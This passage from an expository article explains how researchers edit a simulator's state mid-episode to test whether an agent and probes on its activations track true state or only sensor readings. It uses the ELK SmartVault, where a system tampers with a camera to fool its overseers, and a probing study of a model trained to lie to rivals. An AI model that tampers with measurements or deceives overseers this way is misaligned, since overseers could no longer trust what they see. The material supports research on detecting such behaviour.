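# Editing a simulator's state mid-episode to separate what an agent observes from what is true

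## What a mid-episode edit separates

A simulator is a program that stores a description of a small world, such as a robot's workbench or an Atari game, and updates it one time step at a time. Researchers use simulators to train and test artificial agents, which are programs that receive sensor readings from the world and choose actions in it. Because the whole world is a set of numbers in memory, an experimenter can pause a trial partway through, overwrite some of those numbers and resume it. The experimenter can also separately control what the agent's sensors show from then on. The sensors can then show the opposite of what is true in the simulated world, and the experimenter knows what is true because they set it.

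Such edits are mainly useful for finding out whether an agent's behaviour, and the information in its neural network, follow what is true in its world or only what its sensors show. The two usually coincide. The difference matters when people supervise a capable system through cameras and other instruments, because a system that only makes the readings look right can be mistaken for one that does what they want. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this worry with a vault, a diamond and a camera. A simulated version of that vault is the example here.

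### State, observation and belief

The diamond lies on a pedestal. A camera films it, and an agent controls the doors, the locks and a robot arm. A simulated robber sometimes tries to get in.

The state, s, is everything in the simulator that determines what happens next, whether or not the agent can sense it, including where the diamond is, whether the door is open, where the robber stands, and how slippery the pedestal is. The observation, o, is what the agent's sensors deliver at a time step, here one camera picture. A function g turns states into observations, so o = g(s). Many states can give the same picture. For example, the pedestal looks the same whether the robber is standing behind the camera or has gone home. A latent variable is a part of the state that the current observation does not show directly, such as the robber's position when he is out of shot. At each step the agent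 chooses an action, and the simulator computes the next state from the current state and that action. One complete run is an episode.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) treats this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent then observes o. The function g is the special case of O in which the sensor has no noise.

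An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy that uses only the latest observation does badly when many states produce the same observation. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot navigating an office building, which would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. A good policy therefore needs memory. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) defines a policy as a mapping from histories to actions, where a history is the whole record of observations and actions so far.

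The belief state boils that record down. It consists of the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each state after the observations and actions so far. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a small case with four squares in a row, of which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. At the start the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three plain squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, and the probabilities for the four squares become 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After another move east, still without the goal in sight, they are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The observation was the same both times and the belief moved anyway, because the observer knows how actions work. Each update follows Bayes' rule:

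b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the dynamics to the old probabilities, the factor O weights each state by how well it fits the new observation, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. Once the observer has b, no further detail about the past would improve its estimate of the present state.

This is a standard for an ideal observer, and a real agent may compute nothing like it. Lambrechts and colleagues checked this for recurrent neural networks, which carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. They trained these networks to estimate the value of actions in T-shaped mazes and simulated mountain hikes, where they could compute or approximate the correct belief. During training, the hidden states came to share more information with beliefs about task-relevant variables and less with beliefs about irrelevant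 ones. This gives some reason to expect an agent to keep track of things it cannot currently see if its reward depends on them. It is much less clear whether an agent whose reward comes from the camera picture would keep track of the diamond itself.

To look inside the agent, the experimenter trains a probe, a small model that reads a variable from the agent's internal activations (the numbers its network computes between input and output). The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations h, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction: ŷ = σ(Wh + b), where b is here the constant and σ is the converting function. High accuracy shows that the variable can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low accuracy can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing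 Classifiers*, stresses that even a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information, so finding out what the agent acts on also requires measuring its behaviour.

### Why ordinary episodes cannot settle it

In an ordinary episode the camera works, so the picture shows the diamond on the pedestal exactly when it is there. Suppose someone records 10,000 time steps and trains a probe on labels for whether the diamond is really present. Labelling the same steps by whether the picture shows a diamond would give identical labels and therefore the same probe, so the data can't establish which variable the probe reads. Even if the camera failed on five of the steps, a probe that read only the picture would still detect the real diamond with 99.95% accuracy. Testing on new episodes of the same kind does not help. Behaviour doesn't distinguish the two variables either, because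 an agent that guards the diamond locks the same doors and collects the same reward as one that guards the picture of it.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between two candidate labels "perfect aliasing" and shows how it can mislead. In his experiment, a language model receives a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. He fitted a probe for the truth on ally conversations only, then scored it on rival conversations, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For a model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the probe scored 0.006. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The low score was not evidence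 that the model had suppressed the truth, because a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit from the same activations with a score of 1.000.

That second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. Aliased labels also don't always push a probe the wrong way. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals one fixed answer whatever the bit, the probes fitted on allies alone still tracked the truth fairly well, at 0.815 and 0.969. The ally data did not determine whether a probe would track the truth or the prescribed answer. The same problem arises for the vault, with the picture in place of the prescribed answer. The experimenter needs conflict cases, which are test episodes where the observation indicates a value for the variable in question that differs from its true value. Cameras rarely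 fail on their own, and when they do, often nobody can say afterwards what was really in the room.

### Setting a variable against its usual causes

An edit supplies conflict cases because it is an intervention in the causal sense, meaning that it sets a variable regardless of its usual causes and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. If someone intervenes to set the flame to low while the gas is on high, the meat comes out rare but the gas stays on high, because the intervention changes the flame's effects and not its causes. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) writes this operation as do(X = x), which replaces the function that normally determines X with a constant and keeps everything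 else the same. Overwriting memory to remove the diamond is an intervention on its position at one time step, after which the normal dynamics resume. The edit removes the diamond without the usual causes, so the door stays shut. In a theft, the door opens and a shadow may cross the picture, and an agent could react to those signs without carrying any information about the diamond. An experimenter can also intervene on the observation, by replacing g(s) with a picture they choose.

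### Four manipulations

Since the experimenter controls the state and the sensors separately, four manipulations are available.

| Manipulation | In the vault | True state and picture afterwards | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the state and let the sensors follow | The diamond vanishes and the camera shows an empty pedestal | Agree | Whether the agent drops a plan or memory that the new picture contradicts, and whether a probe responds to the change at all |
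| Change the state and freeze a sensor | The diamond vanishes and the camera still shows it | Disagree | Whether behaviour or a probe follows the true state, if some other source of information carries the change |
| Change only the observation | The diamond stays and the camera shows an empty pedestal | Disagree, the other way round | How far the agent relies on this sensor against its memory and its other sensors |
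| Change a physical parameter | The diamond becomes twice as heavy and looks the same | Agree on everything the picture shows; the weight is not in it | Whether the agent works out a latent variable from the consequences of its actions |

If the sensors update to match the edit, the picture and the true state still agree, so the test cannot show whether a probe tracks the diamond or the picture of it. The test is still worth running, because a probe whose output does not change when the diamond disappears in plain view is broken or tracks something else. There is little point in testing such a probe with a frozen camera.

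A frozen sensor keeps reporting what it would have reported without the edit. If a guard was about to walk past the pedestal, the guard still appears in the picture on time. A sensor stuck on a still image would reveal the edit as soon as something in the room should have moved.

Freezing the camera and changing only the observation work best as a pair. Suppose a probe for "diamond present" drops after the experimenter removes the diamond behind a frozen camera. The probe may be tracking the diamond, or some general sign of disorder that accompanied theft in training. If the experimenter instead leaves the diamond in place and edits the picture to show an empty pedestal, the probe should stay high if it tracks the diamond and drop again if it tracks disorder.

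Physical parameters such as mass and friction count as state because they help determine what happens next. They have their own row because a single picture would not show them even if every sensor worked. The agent has to lift the diamond to find out how heavy it is. Simulated robot benchmarks such as *CausalWorld* (2020) let researchers intervene on properties of the environment, although mainly to study how well learned skills transfer.

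### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The original vault, Christiano and colleagues' SmartVault, is a thought experiment about a security system more capable than the people in charge of it. The system is built around a learned predictor, which takes in the camera stream and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would record. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge by the video, and a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can earn a perfect rating. Yet the predictor could hardly get the doctored video right unless its calculations included the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting that information out.

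The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People train it on situations simple enough that they know the answer, and hope it keeps answering honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that this training could produce.

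The direct translator answers by converting the predictor's internal variables into human terms. For instance, if the predictor stores an entry for what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among the entries and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the video and the action sequence, and reports what a person watching the sensors would conclude from them.

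People answer the training questions correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss (the error that training reduces). The data therefore don't favour the direct translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

The human simulator and the direct translator can give different answers only when the observations conflict with the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for proposed solutions, describes two worlds with identical observations. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show a safe diamond. The human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. The direct translator reads the predictor's variables rather than the video, so it can answer differently, but only if those variables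 differ. If the tampering also makes the predictor wrong, the direct translator repeats the error.

Christiano and colleagues saw that training would favor the direct translator in cases where people watching the video could not tell what had happened but "some other way of knowing" supplied the correct label. Such labels are hard to get outside a simulator. Their first suggestion is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. In a simulator, the experimenter already knows the correct label, having removed the diamond. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) takes advantage of this with a vault made of a few lines of Python, where the diamond is safe if a Diamond object is still in the vault's list at the end.

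They did not expect better labels to solve the problem in the worst case, and their reason applies to edits as well. Say the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the human operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only a few others finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, and training eliminates it. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets every such case right, but it still fails later, when the SmartVault uses a fact about transistors that no human knows. Likewise, an experimenter can write only the edits that somebody has thought of, and a reporter that handles all of them may still be a very good human simulator.

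Edits also tend to give the model a different kind of advantage over the human. In the SmartVault, the person and the predictor have the same video, but the predictor can infer more from it. In a simulator, it is easier to give the agent a sensor that the imagined human observer lacks, such as a scale under the pedestal that keeps working while the camera is frozen. The direct translator should then answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator, which relies only on the camera, should answer that it is still there. Without the scale or another input that registers the loss, the agent receives the same inputs whether or not the diamond is there, and both reporters wrongly answer that it is.

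## Working out what the agent could know after the edit

It is fair to fault an agent for missing an edit only if some evidence of the edit reached it. If the camera is frozen and the vault has no scale, an agent that keeps guarding an empty pedestal is not making a mistake, because only the simulator's memory records the loss. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of simulated travel, finance and software tasks for AI agents, has the same structure. A hidden variable determines whether a particular operation took effect, and the agent sees only what its tools return.

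Access to information can affect an agent's score more than skill does. *EviCraft* (2026) tested agents in Minecraft under two regimes, one of which gave them more access to facts that the terrain hides. The Flash models reached diamond in 76% to 94% of runs under that regime, while the strongest agent under the other reached it in 72%. Someone comparing only these scores could mistake better information for better reasoning. The regimes also differ in other ways, such as whether agents forget blocks they have seen, so access may not explain the whole gap.

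### How evidence can reach the agent

An agent can get evidence of tampering in three ways. The first is to have seen or caused the tampering beforehand. For example, the robber may have held a photograph of the diamond up to the lens in full view, or the agent itself may have sent the command that put the video on a loop. From then on the picture would look the same with or without the diamond, so a good observer stops treating it as evidence of whether the diamond is there. To conclude that the diamond is gone, the observer also needs some reason to expect a theft, such as having seen the robber. The SmartVault's predictor gets its evidence of tampering this way, from the planned actions it receives.

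A second sensor, such as the scale under the pedestal, may still give accurate readings. Engineers have long had to decide which instrument to trust when two disagree. Mengshoel, Darwiche and Uckun, writing about NASA missions, use Bayesian networks to decide from a set of readings whether any sensors have failed. *Particle-Filter-Enabled Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection Without a Model of Faults* (2016) gives each sensor its own prior probability φ of working as intended. The probability of a reading is then φg₁ + (1 − φ)g₀, where g₁ is its probability if the sensor works and g₀ is its probability if the sensor is faulty. g₀ is hard to specify because nobody can list every way a sensor might fail. The agent faces this difficulty even though the experimenter who froze the camera knows exactly how it fails.

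The edited variable may also have later consequences that the agent can observe. If the agent sends the robot arm to move the missing diamond, the gripper closes on nothing. This evidence depends on what the agent does, so two agents in the same edited episode can have good reason to believe different things. The evidence can also be ambiguous at first. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates a supply chain in which the first week of a real canal closure produces the same drop in ship traffic as a false alarm, so even an ideal observer should be unsure that week.

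### The ideal-observer baseline

To find out how much the evidence supports, the experimenter runs a Bayesian filter, which repeats the Bayes' rule update of the belief state at every time step. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, split that update in two. After action a, the filter first predicts where the state has gone:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

It then updates the prediction with the new observation o:

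b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(x, a, o) b̄(x)

Here x runs over all possible states.

The ideal-observer baseline is the probability that this filter assigns to each value of the edited variable at every step, given exactly the observations and actions that the agent received. The filter gets neither the true state nor the time of the edit. Deb and Krishnan explain that if the reference has access to hidden facts, an agent's shortfall against it mixes failures to know those facts with failures to act on facts the agent does know.

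Deb and Krishnan's reference runs an exact filter for each of six hidden processes, such as port congestion and supplier health, and uses the resulting beliefs to place orders. The simulation draws all 26 weeks of hidden events before the agent starts, so the reference and the agent face the same shocks. Each of the four language models tested named 84–88% of the hidden disruptions in its written reasoning, on average within half a week of onset. But their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 matches a rule that ignores the symptoms and 1 matches the reference. The two models below zero named disruptions slightly faster than the two above it. They reported the evidence correctly but still lost money by acting badly on it. Written reasoning gives only a lower bound on what a model has worked out, which strengthens the contrast between what the models inferred and how they acted.

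The sums are easy for a vault with a handful of states. They are usually hard when positions and speeds are continuous, so a particle filter approximates them. It keeps many guesses about the state, called particles, moves each one forward with the simulator's own dynamics, and weights it by how well it fits the new observation. Lambrechts and colleagues approximated beliefs with particles in their mountain hike tasks for this reason. The filter only needs to track what is hidden. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) splits the state into an observed part, which it takes as given, and a hidden part, which the particles cover.

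An edit breaks the normal dynamics, which can make the filter's estimates wrong. If T gives a diamond no chance of leaving a closed vault, the probability of an empty pedestal stays at zero however many readings indicate that it is empty. The filter therefore needs to assign some probability to the edit's outcome, such as the ordinary chance of an unseen theft.

The agent's score should then depend on its distance from the baseline, not from the truth. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use it in *BayesBench* to compare language models' beliefs with the correct ones turn by turn. In a simpler task, where models watched a biased coin and predicted the next flip, they compared single estimates. Smaller models often stayed too close to even odds and larger ones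 often went too far towards certainty, errors that a test of the final answer alone could miss.

The same goes for probes. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, trained a small language model on text that a hidden variable with eight values had subtly influenced. A probe on the model's activations named the current value 57.7% of the time. This is better than it looks, because even an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text had been produced was right only 76.2% of the time.

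### The vault with a scale

Suppose the prior chance that the diamond is gone is 1%. The scale reads "light" with probability 0.95 if the diamond is gone and 0.05 if it is present, and its errors are independent from one step to the next. For now the diamond doesn't move, so the predict step changes nothing. The update is simplest in odds, the probability of "gone" divided by the probability of "present". The odds start at 1 to 99, and each "light" reading multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Without a camera, the probability that the diamond is gone is about 16% after one "light" reading, 78% after two and 99% after three.

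A camera that still shows the diamond lowers the odds that the diamond is gone. If a persistent camera fault would produce this picture with probability 0.001 when the diamond is gone, and a working camera always shows a diamond that is there, the picture multiplies those odds by 0.001. Three, four and five light readings then give about a 6%, 57% and 96% chance that the diamond is gone. The table also includes a much less reliable camera.

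| Light readings in a row | No camera | Camera shows the diamond, fault chance 0.1 | Camera shows the diamond, fault chance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 78% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 99% | 87% | 6% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99% | 57% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

The factor of 0.001 enters only once because the fault is persistent. *Sensor Validation Using Dynamic Belief Networks* (2013) distinguishes persistent faults, which affect every reading, from intermittent ones, which affect only some. The usual way to model a persistent fault is to add a variable for whether the sensor has broken, which stays true once it becomes true. Lascarides does this for a robot's battery meter in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks II*. After the first false picture, more false pictures are expected from a broken camera, so they add no further evidence. An observer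 who treated each picture as a separate one-in-a-thousand fault would multiply the odds by 19 × 0.001 at every step, so its belief in a theft would shrink even while the scale kept reading light.

Even an ideal observer's beliefs lag behind the edit. After three light readings, it still assigns a 94% probability to the diamond being there, although it is gone. Scoring an agent against the true state at that step would penalize it for reasoning correctly.

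The lag lasts longer when the agent thinks sensor failure is less likely. Each time the chance of a fault falls by a factor of 19, the agent needs one more light reading. If the camera fails this way once in a million thefts, the probability of "gone" passes one half only at the seventh reading. An agent that takes a long time to respond may have learned that its camera is very reliable.

The agent's delay should therefore be measured from when its observations could first reveal the edit, rather than from the edit itself. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) change one rule of a grid world partway through a test and ask for the earliest step at which the observations depart from what the old rules predict. An answer at that step earns full marks, a later one partial credit and an earlier one nothing. With a noisy scale,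 no single step reveals the change, so the experimenter can instead record when the baseline passes a chosen level, say 50%, and count how many steps later the agent's belief passes the same level.

A belief that changes too early can also reveal a leak. Suppose the camera is frozen, the vault has no scale, and a probe for "diamond present" drops right after the edit. No evidence could have caused the drop, so information has leaked from the simulator to the agent or the probe, for instance through a slight change in how the picture is drawn. Tests for such leaks belong with the other controls on probes. If the vault has a scale, a leak is harder to spot. A probe that gives "gone" a 95% probability after one low reading from it would be correct only for an observer who ignored the camera and started from even odds, and an agent that rarely saw thefts in training is unlikely to have started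 there.

The predict step matters when theft is possible at any moment. Suppose the scale has read "heavy" twenty times before the edit. Without the predict step, each of those readings would divide the odds of theft by 19, and it would take twenty light readings to return the odds to where they started. With a predict step that gives the diamond a 0.1% chance of disappearing at each step, the old readings are only weak evidence about whether it has disappeared since. With no camera, the next three light readings then raise the probability of theft to about 2%, 29% and 88%. Chattopadhayay and Halder mention that an earlier version of their algorithm accidentally left out the predict step, and omitting it gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change.

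### Choosing the variable to edit

Some variables make much better tests than others, largely because they are more relevant to the agent's task. An agent rewarded for keeping the diamond safe has hardly any reason to track the colour of the pedestal. But a probe can still find information about irrelevant variables. Lambrechts and colleagues added irrelevant variables that drifted at random to their tasks, and gave the networks noisy readings of them. When they added four to the maze, the hidden states held more information about these variables than about the relevant ones, even after training, because random drift produces so much to record. A probe that can read an irrelevant variable may therefore be picking up what the sensors happened to deliver.

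A more general agent might track more. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals, its environment's transition probabilities can be approximately reconstructed from its choices. This is a reason to expect such an agent to have learned how a variable behaves even if the variable is irrelevant to its current task. But the theorem does not cover an agent trained only to guard a diamond, and an agent could learn how often diamonds get stolen without keeping track of whether this one has been.

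The episode must last long enough for evidence of the edit to reach the agent, and how long that takes depends on the variable edited. The scale responds to the missing diamond at the next step, whereas a more slippery pedestal has no effect until something slides on it. The experimenter can find the necessary length by running the filter in advance. With the camera fault at 0.001, the observer needs five more light readings than heavy ones to be 96% confident that the diamond is gone. Since the scale misreads an empty pedestal one time in twenty, seven readings are enough in about 96% of edited episodes. For a variable like slipperiness, the experimenter may have to give the agent a reason to act in a way that reveals it, such as an instruction to move the diamond to another pedestal.

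The edited variable should also have varied in training. If every diamond weighed the same, the agent had no reason to learn how a heavier one affects the arm, so a failure to notice the edit would show only that the edit was new to it. Even when the variable is familiar, an edit can produce histories that were rare in training. Lambrechts and colleagues found that the more randomly the agent acted, the less information their networks' hidden states carried about the correct belief. They still judged that the networks' tracking of that belief generalised reasonably well.

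By these criteria, the diamond's presence is a good choice if thefts occur in training and the vault has a scale running. The pedestal's colour is a poor choice, but it can serve as a comparison. If a probe for colour tracks a hidden edit as well as the probe for the diamond does, the experimenter should suspect a leak.

### When the agent's prior is unknown

All these numbers depend on a prior chance of theft and a chance of camera failure, and nobody wrote either into the agent. A critic can reasonably object that the baseline describes an observer with the experimenter's assumptions, while the agent may have learned different ones. Deb and Krishnan's reference has a similar problem because it uses the simulation's true probabilities, while the language models get only a description in words, which favours the reference somewhat. Samanta and colleagues use more detailed data for one of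 their references than the models receive. They treat that reference as an upper bound and expect the models to fall somewhat short of it.

One reply is to estimate the prior from the training episodes. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) give good grounds for this in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. They trained networks to predict strings of zeros and ones in which the frequency of ones changed at unmarked points. In theory, the predictor with the lowest average error is a Bayesian one whose prior matches how often each kind of sequence occurs in training. The trained networks came close to this predictor. They learned to anticipate changes that came at regular intervals, and the best networks nearly matched the optimal predictor when changes followed a more complicated random rule. Networks trained on one such rule and tested on another performed much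 like an exact Bayesian algorithm that still assumed the old rule.

Jerpelea's experiment also suggests that what a network learns about how its world changes affects what it believes after a change. One model was trained on text in which the hidden variable moved only between neighbouring values on a ring, and a second on text in which it could jump to any value. When both models read the ring text, a probe explained 49% of the variance in the correct beliefs from the first model and 41% from the second. The difference disappeared in the part of each document before the variable first changed, where expectations about changes could not help.

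These are prediction tasks, and an agent trained for reward may approximate Bayes' rule less closely. An agent's architecture can also limit how closely it follows the rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) finds that transformers encode belief states but depart from the Bayesian ideal in predictable ways, because they process a sequence in parallel, while Bayesian updating goes step by step. A small gap between the agent and the baseline is therefore weak evidence of anything.

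Counting also works badly for rare events. De Kleer, Do and colleagues (2008) note in *A framework for continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities* that failure rates in industry usually come from the manufacturer or from service records across a whole fleet. The experimenter has only the training log. If it holds 10,000 episodes and the diamond vanished in 100 of them, it supports a 1% chance of theft fairly well. But if the camera correctly showed an empty pedestal all 100 times, the chance of the fault could be anything from zero to about 3%. For a language model trained on much of the internet, there may be no useful log to count.

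The other reply is to report results over a range of priors. Suppose the chance of a camera fault is fixed at 0.001 and the prior chance of theft ranges from 0.1% to 10%. After three light readings, the probability that the diamond is gone is between 0.7% and 43%, so an agent that still believes the diamond is there is reasonable at every prior in the range. After five, the probability is between 71% and 99.6%, and that belief is no longer reasonable at any of them. If no evidence of the edit has reached the agent, the verdict does not depend on the prior, because the edit then makes no difference to any observer's belief.

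The experimenter should fix the range before looking at the results, because almost any delay is correct under some prior. At the extreme, an agent that gives camera failure a probability of exactly zero will ignore the scale forever, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. If the camera never failed in training, it is hard to call that prior unreasonable. To be able to fault the agent, the experimenter should include some camera failures in its training, with the scale still working.

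## Carrying out the edit in the simulator

Overwriting the diamond's position takes one line of code. Most of the work is making sure nothing else changes. If the edit also jolts the arm or slightly shifts the camera image, the agent may react to that, and the experimenter could mistake the reaction for a sign that the agent knows the diamond is gone.

### The steps in order

The experimenter runs an ordinary episode up to step t, saves everything, and later starts copies of the episode, called branches, from that save. One branch receives the edit, and another receives a sham edit, in which the same code writes the variable's existing value back. The original episode continues without an edit.

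```
run the episode to step t
S = save(simulator, random-number generators, agent's memory)
let the original episode run to its end        # untouched branch

for branch in (sham, edited):
    restore(S)
    if branch is sham:    write(diamond_position, its current value)
    if branch is edited:  write(diamond_position, outside the vault)
    recompute everything that depends on the state
    until the episode ends:
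        observation = what each sensor should report
        action = agent(observation)
        advance the simulator one step with action
        log the true state, observation, action and activations
```

Any difference between the sham branch and the untouched branch comes from the procedure itself. In a deterministic simulator, the two should match exactly. The effect of the edit is the difference between the edited branch and the sham branch.

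The save should include the agent's memory, such as a recurrent network's hidden state. Atari agents often receive the last four frames stacked together, and the buffer holding those frames is usually outside the game, so it needs to be saved too. If the agent picks its actions partly at random, the save should also include the state of its random-number generator.

Branching from a shared save also guards against a biased comparison. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) trained world models (networks that predict what happens next) on pairs of branches that differed only in the action. In an early dataset, where a robot finger pushes a block, they collected pairs in which the action moved the block and pairs in which it did not separately. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by how the samples were set up, without seeing any outcome, and scored 0.834, where guessing scores 0.5.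 They rebuilt the dataset by drawing the setup first, running both branches, labelling the pair by its outcome and balancing the two groups. The classifier's score then fell to 0.500.

In the vault scenario, it would be a mistake to edit the episodes in which the robber is nearby and use the rest as controls, because a probe that tracks the robber would then seem to detect the edit. If every edited branch is paired with a sham-edited branch from the same save, the two groups start from identical states. They stay matched only if the experimenter discards both branches of a pair whenever an edit fails.

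### What a full save contains

Simulators differ in how easily you can extract their whole state. MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, documents its state unusually well. The table follows the list in the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation and adds how an incomplete save would affect the vault.

| Part of the state | What it holds | Likely result of leaving it out |
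|---|---|---|
| Positions and velocities | Where every joint and loose object is, and how fast it moves | The scene jumps |
| Actuator activations | The internal state of motors or muscles that respond gradually | The arm jerks |
| History buffer | Past samples for sensors and motors with a delay | A delayed sensor reports the wrong past |
| Time | The simulation clock | Timed events, such as the guard's round, shift |
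| User inputs | Motor commands, outside forces and other values that the user sets | Wrong forces act on the arm |
| Solver warm start | The previous step's accelerations | Tiny differences appear and may grow |

The warm start is the easiest to overlook. At every step, an iterative solver computes the forces between touching bodies, starting from the previous step's accelerations. A different starting point changes the computed forces only slightly, but small differences grow exponentially in many physical systems, so two runs can soon diverge. MuJoCo calls the whole collection, along with any state that plug-ins declare, the integration state. Two copies with the same integration state produce identical results. Programs built on MuJoCo may use "state" to mean much less. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, the state space of the MuJoCo tasks consists of only positions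 and velocities.

An incomplete save can make replays diverge. Resani and Shi worked with Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, on a different simulator. An early version of their save restored the pose of the bodies but not the collision data or the warm start, and replays from the same save differed by 1.6 units (they don't define the unit). In their image-based version of the task, a block counts as having responded to an action once it moves about 2 pixels, so an error of this kind could plausibly pass for a real effect.

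They replaced the restoration with a seeded reset, which restarts the simulator from the same random seed and replays the same history up to the branching point. This reproduced the branches exactly. The method suits simulators with internal caches that the experimenter cannot reach. However, it only works if the simulator is deterministic, and each branch has to repeat all t steps.

A saved state does not include physical parameters such as masses, friction and shapes, because MuJoCo keeps them in a model structure, apart from the data that change over time. An experimenter who doubles the diamond's mass must therefore restore the original mass before running the next branch. The diamond's inertia should normally scale with its mass, because otherwise the edit also implies a different distribution of weight inside the diamond. Changing a mass while the simulation runs is safe if the experimenter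 then calls a function that updates the quantities depending on it, but changing the size of a shape is not safe.

It is simpler to move the diamond to a shelf outside the vault and set its velocity to zero than to delete it. Deleting it would change the model, and MagBotSim's *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, a tutorial for a simulator based on MuJoCo, warns that changing the model invalidates saved states.

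Edits can also go wrong because MuJoCo has an option to save computing time by putting motionless bodies to sleep. If the experimenter reverses gravity, bodies asleep on the floor stay there until something else wakes them. The ordinary save-and-restore functions wake every sleeping body, which a sham edit would reveal as a difference from the untouched branch. The more serious problem for the vault is that some sensor readings can depend on whether sleeping is switched on, and MuJoCo lists a weight sensor on the floor among those affected. The scale is the agent's main evidence of the theft, so the experimenter should switch sleeping off.

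MagBotSim's tutorial suggests reading the state back after a restore and checking that it equals the saved copy. This confirms that the write worked, but it cannot reveal a component missing from the saved copy, because the state read back omits it too. Running the sham branch forward for a few hundred steps is a better test.

Even a full save may not always give exact replays. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, the robot simulator gives identical results for rigid and jointed bodies on the same hardware and software version, but results can vary between machines. Its physics engine doesn't guarantee identical results for scenes with cloth or other soft bodies. In those scenes, the experimenter can run the sham edit many times and check whether the edited branches fall outside the spread of the sham ones.

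### Why a forward pass must follow the write

MuJoCo stores each joint's position. A function called the forward pass uses these positions to compute where every surface is, which bodies touch and what each sensor reads. Writing a new position does not run this function. After an edit changes the diamond's stored position from the pedestal to the shelf outside, the camera still renders it on the pedestal and the contact list still shows it pressing on the scale until the forward pass runs.

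The next simulation step would correct this, because every step in MuJoCo starts with a forward pass. But the agent may receive its observation before then and, for one step, see a diamond that is no longer there. This would be an unplanned conflict case. MagBotSim's tutorial therefore tells users to run the forward pass after every restore, and the same applies after an edit.

The forward pass can itself change the picture. An ordinary step computes the derived quantities before it moves the bodies, so the picture afterwards is one simulation step behind the true positions. A forward pass after an edit brings the picture up to date, which moves everything in it, including the robot arm, ahead by one simulation step, typically a few milliseconds. A person would never notice this shift, but a probe might. The sham branch contains the same shift, so comparing it with the edited branch cancels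 the effect. The experimenter can also remove the shift by running a forward pass before every observation in every branch.

### CausalWorld and its exposed variables

Some benchmarks have built-in editing tools. *CausalWorld* simulates the TriFinger, a three-fingered robot, in the Bullet physics engine. The robot must push, lift or stack blocks to fill a goal shape. It observes either a list of numbers, such as joint positions and block velocities, or images from three cameras along with three images of the goal.

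Experimenters can set nearly everything in this world. Each variable has two ranges that overlap only at a shared endpoint. Space A is meant for training and space B for testing on unfamiliar values. The numbers here are in the simulator's own units.

| Variable | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical gravity | −10 to −7 | −7 to −4 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
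| Block edge length | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Each colour channel | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

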